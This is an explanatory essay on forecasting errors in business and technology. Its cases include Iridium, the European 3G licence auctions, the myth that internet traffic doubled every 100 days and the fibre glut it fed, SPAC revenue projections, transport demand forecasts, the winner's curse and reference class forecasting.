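| Cost of the system | $3.5bn (1990) | $4.9bn (1997 estimate) | 1.4 |
| Subscribers, end of March 1999 | 100,000 | 10,294 | 0.10 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 1999 | $30m | $1.45m | 0.05 |
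| Subscribers, end of 1999 | 600,000 | 55,000 | 0.09 |

The 100,000 figure was a promise to lenders and investors, according to Computerworld's *Iridium woes cast a shadow over satellite services* (1999). The $30 million was a minimum that the banks set in their loan agreement, RCR Wireless reported. Iridium may privately have expected different figures. The banks also wanted at least 27,000 satellite subscribers and extended the deadline three times.

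Iridium defaulted on $1.5 billion of loans on August 11, 1999, according to CNNfn's *Iridium closer to brink* (1999), and filed for bankruptcy two days later. It probably had about 20,000 subscribers then, the number in The Wall Street Journal's article. NYU Stern gives 55,000 for that summer, but MacCormack and Herman date the same figure to the end of the year, which fits better with the 10,294 subscribers Iridium had in March.

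Iridium had debts of $3.4 billion and owed its creditors more than $100 million a quarter. Analysts thought a typical customer would talk for 50 to 70 minutes a month. Motorola had first planned to charge $50 a month plus $3 a minute, so a customer who talked for 60 minutes a month would pay $2,760 a year. At that rate, payments to creditors would have used up the revenue from about 145,000 customers. Iridium needed several times that many because it sold its minutes wholesale through local partners and had to run the satellites.

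While Motorola was building those satellites, ordinary mobile networks took most of Iridium's market. In the late 1980s mobile phones worked only in a few large cities. By the end of 1998 the United States had 69 million subscribers, and business travellers could use their own phones in many of the places where Iridium had expected to sell them satellite phones. Edward Staiano, Iridium's chief executive, admitted in 1997 that the company had "underestimated the growth of cellular". The mistake is hard to excuse, because Motorola made mobile phones and AT&T had been forecasting up to 30 million American subscribers before Motorola's engineers started work on Iridium.

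The product was also poor. The phone cost $3,000, was as big as a brick and did not work inside buildings. Iridium's advertising brought in 1.5 million enquiries, but only a few thousand people signed up, so many people evidently liked the idea until they learned more about it. A better phone would have sold more. But six months after Iridium cut the price to $1,000 in June 1999, it still had only 55,000 subscribers, though its bankruptcy must have put some buyers off.

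American mobile operators opened city by city, so they could see how many people signed up in one place before building in the next. Iridium needed a full constellation of 66 satellites before it could offer the global service it was selling, and low-orbit satellites wear out after about five years. Iridium's slow sales did not in themselves prove that its market was small, since American mobile networks together had fewer than 50,000 customers in early 1984, a few months after the Chicago launch. But unlike those networks, Iridium had to spend its money before it could see how many people would sign up.

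At least one investment bank had been more careful. In October 1997, analysts at CIBC Oppenheimer forecast between 20,000 and 180,000 subscribers in the first twelve months of service, and wrote that no quantitative data supported either optimism or pessimism. The range was very wide but probably contained the outcome. Lehman Brothers, by contrast, forecast 825,000 subscribers by 1999.

### The European 3G auctions

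In 2000 European governments began selling licences for 3G networks, which would carry internet pages, music and pictures as well as calls. Six auctions that year raised about $95 billion, including $46.3 billion in Germany and $35.4 billion in Britain, according to ITU's *Outcome of 3G mobile licence auctions*. By March 2001 the industry had paid around €150 billion for licences across Europe and committed to spending as much again on networks, according to European Voice's *Market forecasts in free-fall after 300 billion euro WAP gamble* (2001).

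Companies expected to offer 3G services from 2002. Barnard (2000) reported that Vodafone, the British operator, was "well on track" to get 20% to 25% of its revenue from data by 2004 and expected positive returns within four to seven years. France Télécom hoped for a return in less than seven years. Market researchers were even more optimistic. Strategy Analytics (2001) forecast a global mobile data market of $450 billion by 2010.

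There were already signs that Europe was not ready for 3G. Customers could reach simple internet pages through WAP, but they typically waited 30 seconds between clicks. Only 4% of the 243 million mobile phones sold in Europe in 2000 could use it, and only half of their owners did, or about 5 million people. The Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo warned that European companies were overestimating 3G revenue. It knew the business better than they did, since its own mobile internet service had gained more than 15 million subscribers in under two years.

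DoCoMo's success also showed that customers would pay for mobile data, even on slower networks, if the phones and services were good enough. European bidders had assumed that faster networks would be enough. The new revenue had still not arrived by 2006, according to MobilityTechzone (2012). Many companies delayed their networks, and some handed back their licences or lost them. Tech Monitor had warned that licence holders might have to write off what they had paid.

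Mobile data became a mass business only after the iPhone and other smartphones appeared from 2007. In 2012 Dutch operators paid €3.8 billion, about $5 billion, for spectrum for the next generation of networks. The government had expected €400 million to €500 million, and the Dutch 3G auction of 2000 had raised $2.5 billion. The two auctions covered different frequencies, and high bids had been a poor guide to revenue before, but in 2012 operators could base their bids on several years of smartphone use.

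An auction price is an imperfect measure of what a bidder expects to earn. Established operators feared losing their existing customers if they had no 3G licence, so they had reason to pay more than the new services were worth on their own. Prices also depended on competition. Britain raised about $600 per inhabitant in April 2000, while Switzerland, which attracted only four bidders for its four licences, raised about $17 that December. Companies' forecasts for 3G had probably become more pessimistic over those eight months, but hardly by enough to explain such a difference. Auctions also tend to select the most optimistic bidder, a problem called the winner's curse. *3G mobile telecommunications licenses in Europe* examines 17 countries and finds some evidence that companies overbid.

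### Errors of size and errors of timing

AT&T and Iridium made size errors, meaning they misjudged how large a market would eventually become. AT&T's forecast was far too low and Iridium's far too high. The 3G bidders made a timing error, meaning they misjudged when a market would reach a given size. So did the railway investors of the 1840s who expected by 1850 the profits that the industry earned 25 years later.

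Timing errors can cost just as much. Suppose a company pays €10 billion for a 20-year licence and expects a profit of €1.25 billion a year from the third year. At a discount rate of 8% a year, which allows for what the money could earn elsewhere, those profits are worth about €10 billion today, so the company should break even. If the same annual profit starts six years later, it is worth only €5.1 billion. The company would lose about half its investment despite forecasting the annual profit correctly, partly because it had to wait and partly because the licence still expired on the original date.

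The two errors look alike in the early years because both leave sales short of the forecast. It is easier to tell them apart by the reason for the shortfall than by its size. European 3G operators lacked good phones, but manufacturers were likely to make better ones, so an operator with enough cash could reasonably wait. Iridium was losing customers to ground networks that covered more of the world every year, so waiting would only have worsened its position.

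## How did a false growth rate shape the internet build-out?

The 3G bidders had to guess demand for services that barely existed. The companies building the internet's backbones, the long-distance fibre-optic lines that link local networks, had an easier task because the traffic was already running through their own cables. Yet in the late 1990s much of the industry believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year.

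Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.5-fold in one year and about 25,000-fold in four. Traffic that doubles yearly grows only 16-fold in four years.

### A growth rate from 1996

The claim came from UUNET, a large backbone operator owned by the American telephone company WorldCom. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traces it to a 1997 white paper in which Inktomi, an internet software company, quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, point out that Inktomi had used no data from after 1996, so the claim was already out of date when Inktomi published it.

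In 1995 and 1996 the claim had been nearly true. Web browsers and flat monthly fees brought millions of ordinary people online. Traffic on American backbones rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 terabytes a month two years later, doubling every 112 days. Growth then fell back to roughly 100% a year, as in the early 1990s.

UUNET kept using the figure partly because it was measuring capacity rather than traffic. In a November 2000 email, which Gregory Soo (2000) reposted to a network engineers' mailing list, O'Dell explained that traffic was doubling every year but that UUNET's capacity had to double about every four months to handle it. He measured capacity by multiplying the speed of each line by its length, so a longer network could count as larger while carrying hardly any more traffic. According to a UUNET source cited in *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi,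 2000), if the company extended a network from 100 miles to 1,000 miles with lines of the same speed, it counted the network as ten times larger.

O'Dell argued that networks needed spare capacity on many routes because every city had to reach every other city and traffic shifted unpredictably between them. This is a good reason for capacity to grow somewhat faster than traffic. But doubling every four months multiplies capacity by eight each year. If traffic doubled each year, capacity per unit of traffic would grow 256-fold in four years, which few networks can have needed. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that on the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001 and capacity by 165%.

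People who knew UUNET disagree about how misleading the company was. Jessica Yu (2010), a former UUNET engineer, remembered the figure as describing UUNET's own traffic over a limited period and thought it unfair to assume deliberate deception. Odlyzko (2010) replied that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own company's capacity. Neither account excuses the statement Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, made to *The Washington Post* in September 2000: "Over the past five years, Internet usage has doubled every three months."

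### Measuring the traffic

Backbone operators kept their traffic figures secret, so Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then both researchers at AT&T, had to estimate total traffic without them. One check started with America's home users, who had about 20 million active accounts. Each account was online for about 25 hours a month and downloaded about 5,000 bits per second during that time, for a total of roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so total traffic was probably at least 2,000 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko also added up the traffic at the public exchange points where networks passed data to each other, and found that it had grown by about 100% a year since late 1996.

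The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's later estimates, from *Growth of the Internet* (2001), with what the 100-day rule would have produced from the same starting point.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million |
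| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the 100-day rule overstated internet traffic by a factor of at least a thousand. Anyone could have noticed the error. The rule implied 37 million terabytes a month, which is about 750,000 bits per second, day and night, for each of America's 150 million internet users. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second.

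Coffman and Odlyzko's figures are rough, and they used "doubling" for any growth rate between 70% and 150% a year. In a separate worldwide series in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), traffic grew 35-fold between 1997 and 2001, or about 140% a year, which is near the top of that range.

They were too optimistic about the following decade. In 2001 they saw reasonable arguments that traffic would keep doubling every year until 2010, which would have multiplied it 512 times. It grew 79-fold in the worldwide series, or 62% a year. Growth has slowed much more since then. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) reports that traffic at internet exchange points grew by 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024.

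### Why the claim survived

The claim gained authority as prominent people and institutions repeated it. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated it twice, once as UUNET's estimate and once as fact. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission until 1997, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999, without giving a source. Later in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up.

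Many engineers knew the claim was false but rarely said so in public. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the same mailing list what they had believed at the time, and described their answers in *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Those at small or young companies had often taken the claim seriously because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at the large networks could tell it was false from the data they exchanged with UUNET and from what equipment suppliers told them. Some kept quiet because they did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and some because the claim was useful when they asked their own managers for money. Executives at Genuity, another backbone operator, feared that if they admitted to slower growth, people would think the company was losing customers to its rivals.

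AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that traffic was growing tenfold each year. At the end of 2000 its managers called Odlyzko in to explain why his estimate was so much lower, and he persuaded them that the true figure was about twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was doubling every year rather than falling by 60%, as the tenfold figure implied. Odlyzko expected his audience to be pleased, but many seemed disappointed, partly because a story about losing ground had helped them get more resources from the company.

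A false growth rate for the whole market did more harm than an ordinary forecasting error inside one company, because each rival that compared its own healthy growth with the claim had reason to think it was falling behind and should build faster. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* describes carriers rushing to lay new long-distance cables on land and under the sea. Equipment makers also had reason to believe the claim, because they had lacked products that could handle the real surge of 1995 and 1996.

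The contradictions were visible in public statements and revenue figures. John Sidgmore, the WorldCom executive who ran its internet business, said in an interview in early 1998 that internet revenue was doubling each year and that UUNET's bandwidth was growing tenfold. Both could be true only if prices had collapsed or most of the new capacity was idle, and UUNET had not cut its prices much. In 2000 WorldCom's revenue from business internet connections rose 56%, from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, was meanwhile talking about traffic only doubling each year.

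### Five times the fibre, 500 times the capacity

Companies that laid new cable also misjudged supply. Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light, and in the 1990s equipment makers learned to send many colours of light down one strand at once, each carrying its own data. An operator could then multiply a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends and along the route, without digging up the cable.

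Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in America grew about fivefold and the potential capacity of each strand about a hundredfold, so total potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Even George Gilder, a technology writer famous for his optimism, had expected less. According to *What Next?*, he forecast in 1995 that deployed bandwidth would triple every year, which would have multiplied it by 81 over four years.

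Demand for long-distance capacity grew only about fourfold because the internet was still a small part of what the cables carried. This estimate follows from Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997.

| | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years | Size if the internet doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 | 248,000 |
| Private business lines and similar services | 45 | 40% | 173 | 173 |
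| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 | about 249,000 |

The build-out was a fairly reasonable response to the false 100-day claim. If the claim had been true, total demand would have grown almost 2,500-fold, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small.

By the early 2000s, widely used equipment could send about 0.8 terabits per second down one strand of fiber, according to *Implications for the Long Distance Network*. Total traffic on American internet backbones averaged at most about 0.1 terabits per second in December 2000. One strand could in principle have carried seven times that average, although real networks need many routes and spare capacity for busy hours.

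Some investors accepted that capacity was growing faster than traffic but expected traffic to catch up. Jack Grubman, a prominent Wall Street telecoms analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. Britain's academic network, JANET, provided a test of this idea in May 1998, when it doubled the capacity of its link to America. A press release reported brisk use of the new line and mentioned suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily statistics and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

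### Losses and fraud

With so much capacity for sale, prices fell by an average of 65% a year in the two years before September 2002, to about an eighth of their earlier level. At that rate, a carrier whose traffic doubled every year would lose 30% of its revenue each year. Dreazen cites an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use.

That number exaggerates the waste somewhat. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* discusses a similar estimate of 3%. Those who made it warned that it left out the spare capacity operators keep in case a line fails, about 40% of a typical network, and that some places had real shortages. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, quotes analysts who said that most routes between large cities were filling up quickly and that the new carriers had pursued growth at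 any cost. Full routes are hard to reconcile with such steep price falls, but these analysts were right that few homes or offices had fibre connections. Customers on slow modems could not generate enough traffic to fill the lines between cities.

In *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) estimates that real investment in the American telecoms bubble was about $150 billion, and judges that about $100 billion of this was wasted on long-distance fibre. Global Crossing, 360networks, XO Communications and WorldCom all filed for bankruptcy. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. The bankrupt companies' fibre stayed on the market. Companies that had shed their debts could charge even less than before, which put more pressure on those still paying theirs.

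WorldCom exaggerated how fast the internet was growing, and it separately committed accounting fraud that exaggerated its own profits. It did this mainly by recording the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as investments rather than running costs. Recording a $100 fee as a running cost lowers that year's profit by $100, while recording it as an asset that will last ten years lowers the profit by only $10. By September 2002 the known irregularities came to more than $7.4 billion, and a court later sentenced Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive, to 25 years in prison.

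Dozens of companies with honest accounts relied on the same growth rate, so the fraud can't explain the glut, but it probably made the losses worse. Odlyzko thinks that insiders could see the lack of demand by 2001 and that creative accounting postponed the financial collapse until 2002. WorldCom's inflated profits must also have made its rivals' plans look more achievable than they were.

### Online shopping grew as forecast, but many shops failed

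The other half of the boom was the dot-coms, companies that sold goods, services or advertising over the internet. Forecasts of their market were much more accurate. *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (Henry, Cooke and colleagues, June 1999), a Commerce Department report, collects several private forecasts of American online retail sales. The outcomes below are rounded from the Census Bureau's later figures, which leave out online travel agencies.

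| Date of forecast | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Sales ten years after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 2000 | $7bn | $28bn | 4.0 | $170bn |
| 1999 | 2002 | $40bn–$80bn | $45bn | 0.6–1.1 | $230bn |

The first forecast was far too low, and sales had probably passed $7 billion by 1998. Forecasters then raised their numbers sharply, and the outcome fell near the bottom of the new range. This is a good result considering that the dot-com crash and a recession came in between, and that forecasters knew little about current sales. Their estimates of online sales in 1998, a year that had already ended, ran from $7 billion to $15 billion.

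Forecasts of trade between businesses over the internet are harder to score, because the official statistics that followed also counted electronic orders over private networks, which large companies had used since long before the web. In 1998 analysts expected this trade to reach $300 billion a year by 2002, and by the end of 1998 Forrester Research was forecasting $1.3 trillion by 2003.

Many online shops collapsed even though shoppers came roughly as forecast. Pets.com closed in November 2000, and the toy shop eToys and the online grocer Webvan went bankrupt in 2001. A correct forecast of the whole market is little help in predicting any one company's share of it. If ten shops each plan to win a fifth of the market, their plans add up to twice the market, much as rival railways had counted the same coach passengers. The 100-day claim encouraged such plans. Odlyzko argues that if the internet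 really grew 16-fold in a year, investors could believe that the first company into a market would be unbeatable and that no price was too high to be first. By his account, most new online products and services still took about a decade to spread widely.

Amazon was among the first and succeeded, yet anyone who bought its shares at their peak in December 1999 lost more than 90% within two years and did not break even until 2009. Society did better than most shareholders. Odlyzko estimates that dot-coms used only $10 billion to $20 billion of real investment, and he judged in 2008 that Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures had cost.

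After the crash, the consensus was too pessimistic about online advertising. Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 most people saw no business case for it or for online search. American online advertising revenue fell from about $8 billion in 2000 to $6 billion in 2002, but passed $20 billion in 2007. Much of that money went to Google, whose founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had written in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users.

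## What do large samples show about long-range forecasts, and why do they err?

The famous cases of railways, mobile phones and the internet show how forecasts go wrong, but not how often. Measuring that takes large samples, and few of these compare companies' long-range forecasts of their own revenue with the results, because most companies never publish such forecasts. The main exception is a group of American companies that listed through blank-cheque mergers. Studies of company growth, transport projects, stock market predictions and new technologies provide only indirect evidence.

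### Companies that forecast their own revenue

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell that raises money from the public and looks for a private business to merge with. The business becomes a listed company without holding a share offering of its own. Ordinary public offerings lack the legal protection for honest forecasts, but lawyers generally assumed that it applied to SPAC mergers, so many of the businesses published long-range projections.

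In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) found that 80% of companies merging with SPACs gave projections, which reached nearly four years ahead on average. Companies met or beat only 35% of the revenue projections that were old enough to check. If projections were as likely to be too low as too high, companies would meet or beat about half of them.

That percentage counts a miss of 1% as a failure, so it doesn't show how large the misses were. The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* gives the errors as a share of each company's assets before the merger.

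| | Forecasts | Met or beaten | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 102 | 42% | 0% | −13% |
| Two years ahead | 39 | 21% | −6% | −22% |

Most one-year projections were close, and a minority fell far short. The two-year projections were clearly worse, though there were only 39 of them.

Most of the longer projections were too recent to check, so Blankespoor and colleagues compared them with what other companies had achieved. The SPAC businesses projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently gone public in the usual way had grown by 41%. A business that met the average five-year projection would have been ahead of 97% of those companies.

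A few extreme projections pull that average up. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) reports that projected compound growth across 373 businesses had a mean of 68% a year but a median of only 39%. Some misses were also modest. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that every space company that had listed through a SPAC looked likely to miss its 2021 forecast of 2023 revenue. One of them, Rocket Lab, expected about $67 million in the third quarter and needed $83 million in the fourth to reach its forecast of $267 million for the year.

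Companies that listed through SPACs were mostly young, and some may have chosen that route because it let them advertise their forecasts. So their forecasting record is probably worse than that of companies in general.

### How long fast growth lasts

Long-range revenue forecasts for young companies usually assume that fast growth will continue. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) measured how often it does. The study followed American listed companies from 1951 to 1997, about 2,900 in an average year. Only about 10% grew by more than 18% a year over ten years, enough to multiply their size by five. Among large companies, the top tenth grew by about 16% a year. Over five years, only the fastest 2% increased their sales by more than about 40% a year.

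Even these figures are somewhat too high, because they count reinvested dividends as growth and leave out companies that disappeared. Of an average of 2,900 companies, only 1,265 were still there ten years later.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether fast-growing companies keep growing fast. About 3% of companies would beat the median five years in a row by chance alone. The researchers found some persistence in sales growth, but essentially none beyond chance in earnings growth, and little even among technology companies. They suggest that competition is the reason, because high profits attract rivals. The evidence therefore gives some support to forecasting sales by extending a recent trend, but almost none to forecasting profit that way.

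### Rail and road traffic

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compares forecast traffic with actual traffic in the opening year for 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. It uses the forecasts officials had when they decided to build. The projects were public works rather than company ventures, but their promoters also had to forecast demand before anyone could use what they built.

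| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 25 | 183 |
| Average forecast ratio | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Traffic more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

The average rail forecast was about twice the actual traffic. The rail column leaves out two German lines that Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated as outliers. With those lines included, actual traffic averaged 61% of the forecast, which is still very poor. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but they were too low about as often as they were too high.

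Neither kind of forecast improved over the thirty years, despite better models. The errors were expensive. Bangkok's Skytrain, for example, carried only two-fifths of the passengers forecast when it opened. Its operator ran shortened trains, which left it with platforms that were too long and carriages parked in the depot.

### Ranges that are too narrow

For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked the executives to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each executive gave a central forecast, a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the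 low and high figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

The 13,346 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. The forecasts covered only 40 outcomes, over overlapping periods that included the 2008 crash. More than nine in ten of the executives who received the survey didn't answer it.

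But a second comparison does not depend on those particular years. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that historical spread, even a perfectly centred 14.5-point range would contain the outcome only 34% of the time. Narrow ranges alone can therefore account for the poor score. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) later found that the central forecasts were unbiased on average. Executives widened their ranges after a miss but stayed overconfident.

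Finance chiefs may also be overconfident about their own companies, which they know better than the stock market. In one 2007 survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked for the same three figures for the return on the company's own investments that year. The answers implied a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, while the return on capital of listed companies had a standard deviation of 36.5 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a return averaged over a project's life should vary less than a single year's, and nobody knows how the projects turned out. Still, executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market tended to do the same for their own projects, which suggests that their overconfidence is general.

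### Technology forecasts

Government agencies and research institutes make many technology forecasts, often with no product to sell. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of such forecasts and found that only method and time horizon affected accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The sample contained 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

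One of the same researchers then checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead (Mullins, 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

| Method or subject | Forecasts | Successful |
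|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Technology, all methods | 128 | 37% |
| The economy, all methods | 91 | 18% |

The gap between trends and experts is less decisive than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, whose questions may simply have been harder or vaguer. One of its forecasts was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study for a grant-making foundation, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that we can learn very little from such exercises, because forecasters seldom stated how confident they were and nobody could tell how hard their questions had been.

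Computing seems easier to forecast than most fields. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel review 100 forecasts from 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct. Even so, a company can correctly forecast what computers will do and still misjudge what customers will pay, as the buyers of 3G licences did.

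### Telling the causes apart

Optimism is only one possible reason for forecasts that are too high. Promoters may also exaggerate on purpose to win funds, or rely on the same mistaken source. Or they may make honest errors, and investors pick the highest forecasts. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Optimism | Private forecasts are as high as public ones, and remain high when nothing is at stake |
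| Deliberate overstatement | Private forecasts are lower, and public ones become more cautious once the money has arrived |
| One shared source | Many forecasters make the same error, and those who take their own measurements avoid it |
| Selection | Independent estimates are well below the winning forecast but not below the losing ones |

Outsiders seldom see private forecasts, so optimism is hard to observe directly. Forecasts by people with less at stake are a partial substitute. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts on all subjects combined, which suggests that people are not always optimistic. But a measure of timing leaves out the most optimistic forecasts, those of events that never happen, because there is no actual date to compare with the forecast.

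The evidence for deliberate overstatement is better. Flyvbjerg and colleagues gathered explanations for the forecasting errors in 234 transport projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was one of the two leading explanations for rail projects but not a main one for road projects. Rail promoters generally have to compete harder for money. However, some of the explanations came from researchers rather than project managers, so not all of them are admissions by people involved in the projects.

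SPAC founders, known as sponsors, had an even clearer motive. A sponsor typically received 20% of the SPAC's shares but kept them only if it completed a merger, usually within two years. Dambra and colleagues cite an estimate that sponsors were ahead by $51 million on average one year after the deal. In the year after the merger, only 38% of the businesses gave any guidance, and it reached just 0.61 years ahead. Incentives explain this sudden change better than optimism does, although the businesses may just have adopted the usual practice of listed companies, which rarely publish long forecasts. Dambra and colleagues also found that higher projected growth attracted more buying by small investors and predicted poor share performance and lawsuits. Their tests can't rule out that the most ambitious businesses were simply the riskiest.

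The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days is the clearest case of a shared source, since researchers who made their own estimates got a very different answer. Danish road planning is another case. Traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and planners adjusted their models as if the fall were permanent. The fall was temporary, and by the second half of the 1980s their forecasts were far too low, with the average error up from 3% to 55%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the error to "assumption drag", Ascher's (1979) term for continuing to use an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

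### The winner's curse in numbers

Selection can produce forecasts that are too high even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten companies each estimate the yearly revenue of a network that would really earn $100 million. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. A typical set, in millions, would be:

69, 80, 87, 92, 98, 102, 108, 113, 120, 131

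The forecasts average exactly $100 million. But the company that expects $131 million is the most eager to build, so it outbids the others. It then earns $100 million, which gives it a forecast ratio of 0.76. Anyone who later studies finished networks will see only that company and may conclude that the whole industry is optimistic. This is the winner's curse, which also affects bidders in auctions.

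The disappointment grows with the number of companies and the size of their errors. The table shows the average winning forecast in millions of dollars, with the forecast ratio in brackets.

| Companies | Standard deviation of $20m | Standard deviation of $40m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) |
| 2 | 111 (0.90) | 123 (0.82) |
| 5 | 123 (0.81) | 147 (0.68) |
| 10 | 131 (0.76) | 162 (0.62) |
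| 100 | 150 (0.67) | 200 (0.50) |

New technologies should suffer most, because estimates of their revenue vary most and many companies want to build them.

Real projects differ in quality, so the highest estimate is often the highest partly because the project is better. If the true revenues of ten projects also had a standard deviation of $20 million around an average of $100 million, the highest estimate would average $144 million and the project behind it would earn $122 million on average. An investor who backed that project would have made a good choice, even though its revenue would typically fall $22 million short of the estimate.

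Selection also weakens the case that rail promoters must have lied. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that rail forecasts were too high too consistently for honest error to explain. But in the first example, everybody is honest and the winning estimate is still too high 999 times out of 1,000. If rail forecasts were honest but as noisy as road forecasts, and governments built only the line with the highest traffic forecast out of every ten equally good ones, the forecasts for finished lines would be roughly 80% too high. The actual figure was 106%. Governments don't choose lines on traffic forecasts alone, so the true effect of selection must be smaller than this. It also can't explain why people involved said forecasts were slanted, so probably both selection and deliberate slanting raised the forecasts.

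### When forecasts are too low

A promoter needs a high forecast to get a project started, but the managers of a listed company worry more about missing the forecast they gave shareholders last quarter. If they expect revenue of $100 million and announce $95 million, a result of $100 million pleasantly surprises shareholders and gives a forecast ratio of 1.05. If they announce $105 million, the same result disappoints shareholders and the shares may fall.

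SPACInsider (2021), a trade publication that covers SPACs, compared the projections of companies that merged in 2020 with their revenue for that year, and denied that SPAC businesses exaggerated their projections. It also accused listed companies of deliberately underselling their guidance. The publication had an interest in defending SPACs, but its finding is compatible with the academic studies, since many of the projections must have been made after the year had begun.

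Whether a forecast is too high or too low thus depends partly on how soon someone will check it. The same managers are likely to aim too high in a four-year projection that wins funding today and too low in guidance for the next quarter. Anthropic's forecast of its July 2026 run rate was short-range and easy to check, and it was well below the actual result.

Selection can also make cost forecasts too low. A client who takes the cheapest of ten honest bids will usually pick a contractor who underestimated the work. This, along with estimates that left out known expenses, may have contributed to the cost overruns on Victorian railways.

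### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a method that avoids having to decide which cause is at work. Reference class forecasting, which grew out of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's research, starts from the record of similar projects and largely ignores the details of the new one. For a city planning its first metro, it would go like this:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, large enough for statistics but similar enough for a fair comparison. The city could use the rail projects in the study.
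2. Work out how their results were distributed. Traffic averaged 49% of the forecast, and 72% of the lines got less than 60% of it.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. If the city's planners forecast 100,000 passengers a day, the class suggests about 49,000, with a 72% chance of fewer than 60,000. The planners should expect to do better only if they have a good reason to think they forecast better than their predecessors did.

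Even here the answer depends on a judgement about whether to include the two German outliers. Including them raises the central figure to about 60,000. The city has little reason to leave them out, because a line can turn out to be unexpectedly popular.

Kahneman's own example is a school curriculum he helped write in Israel. His colleagues expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

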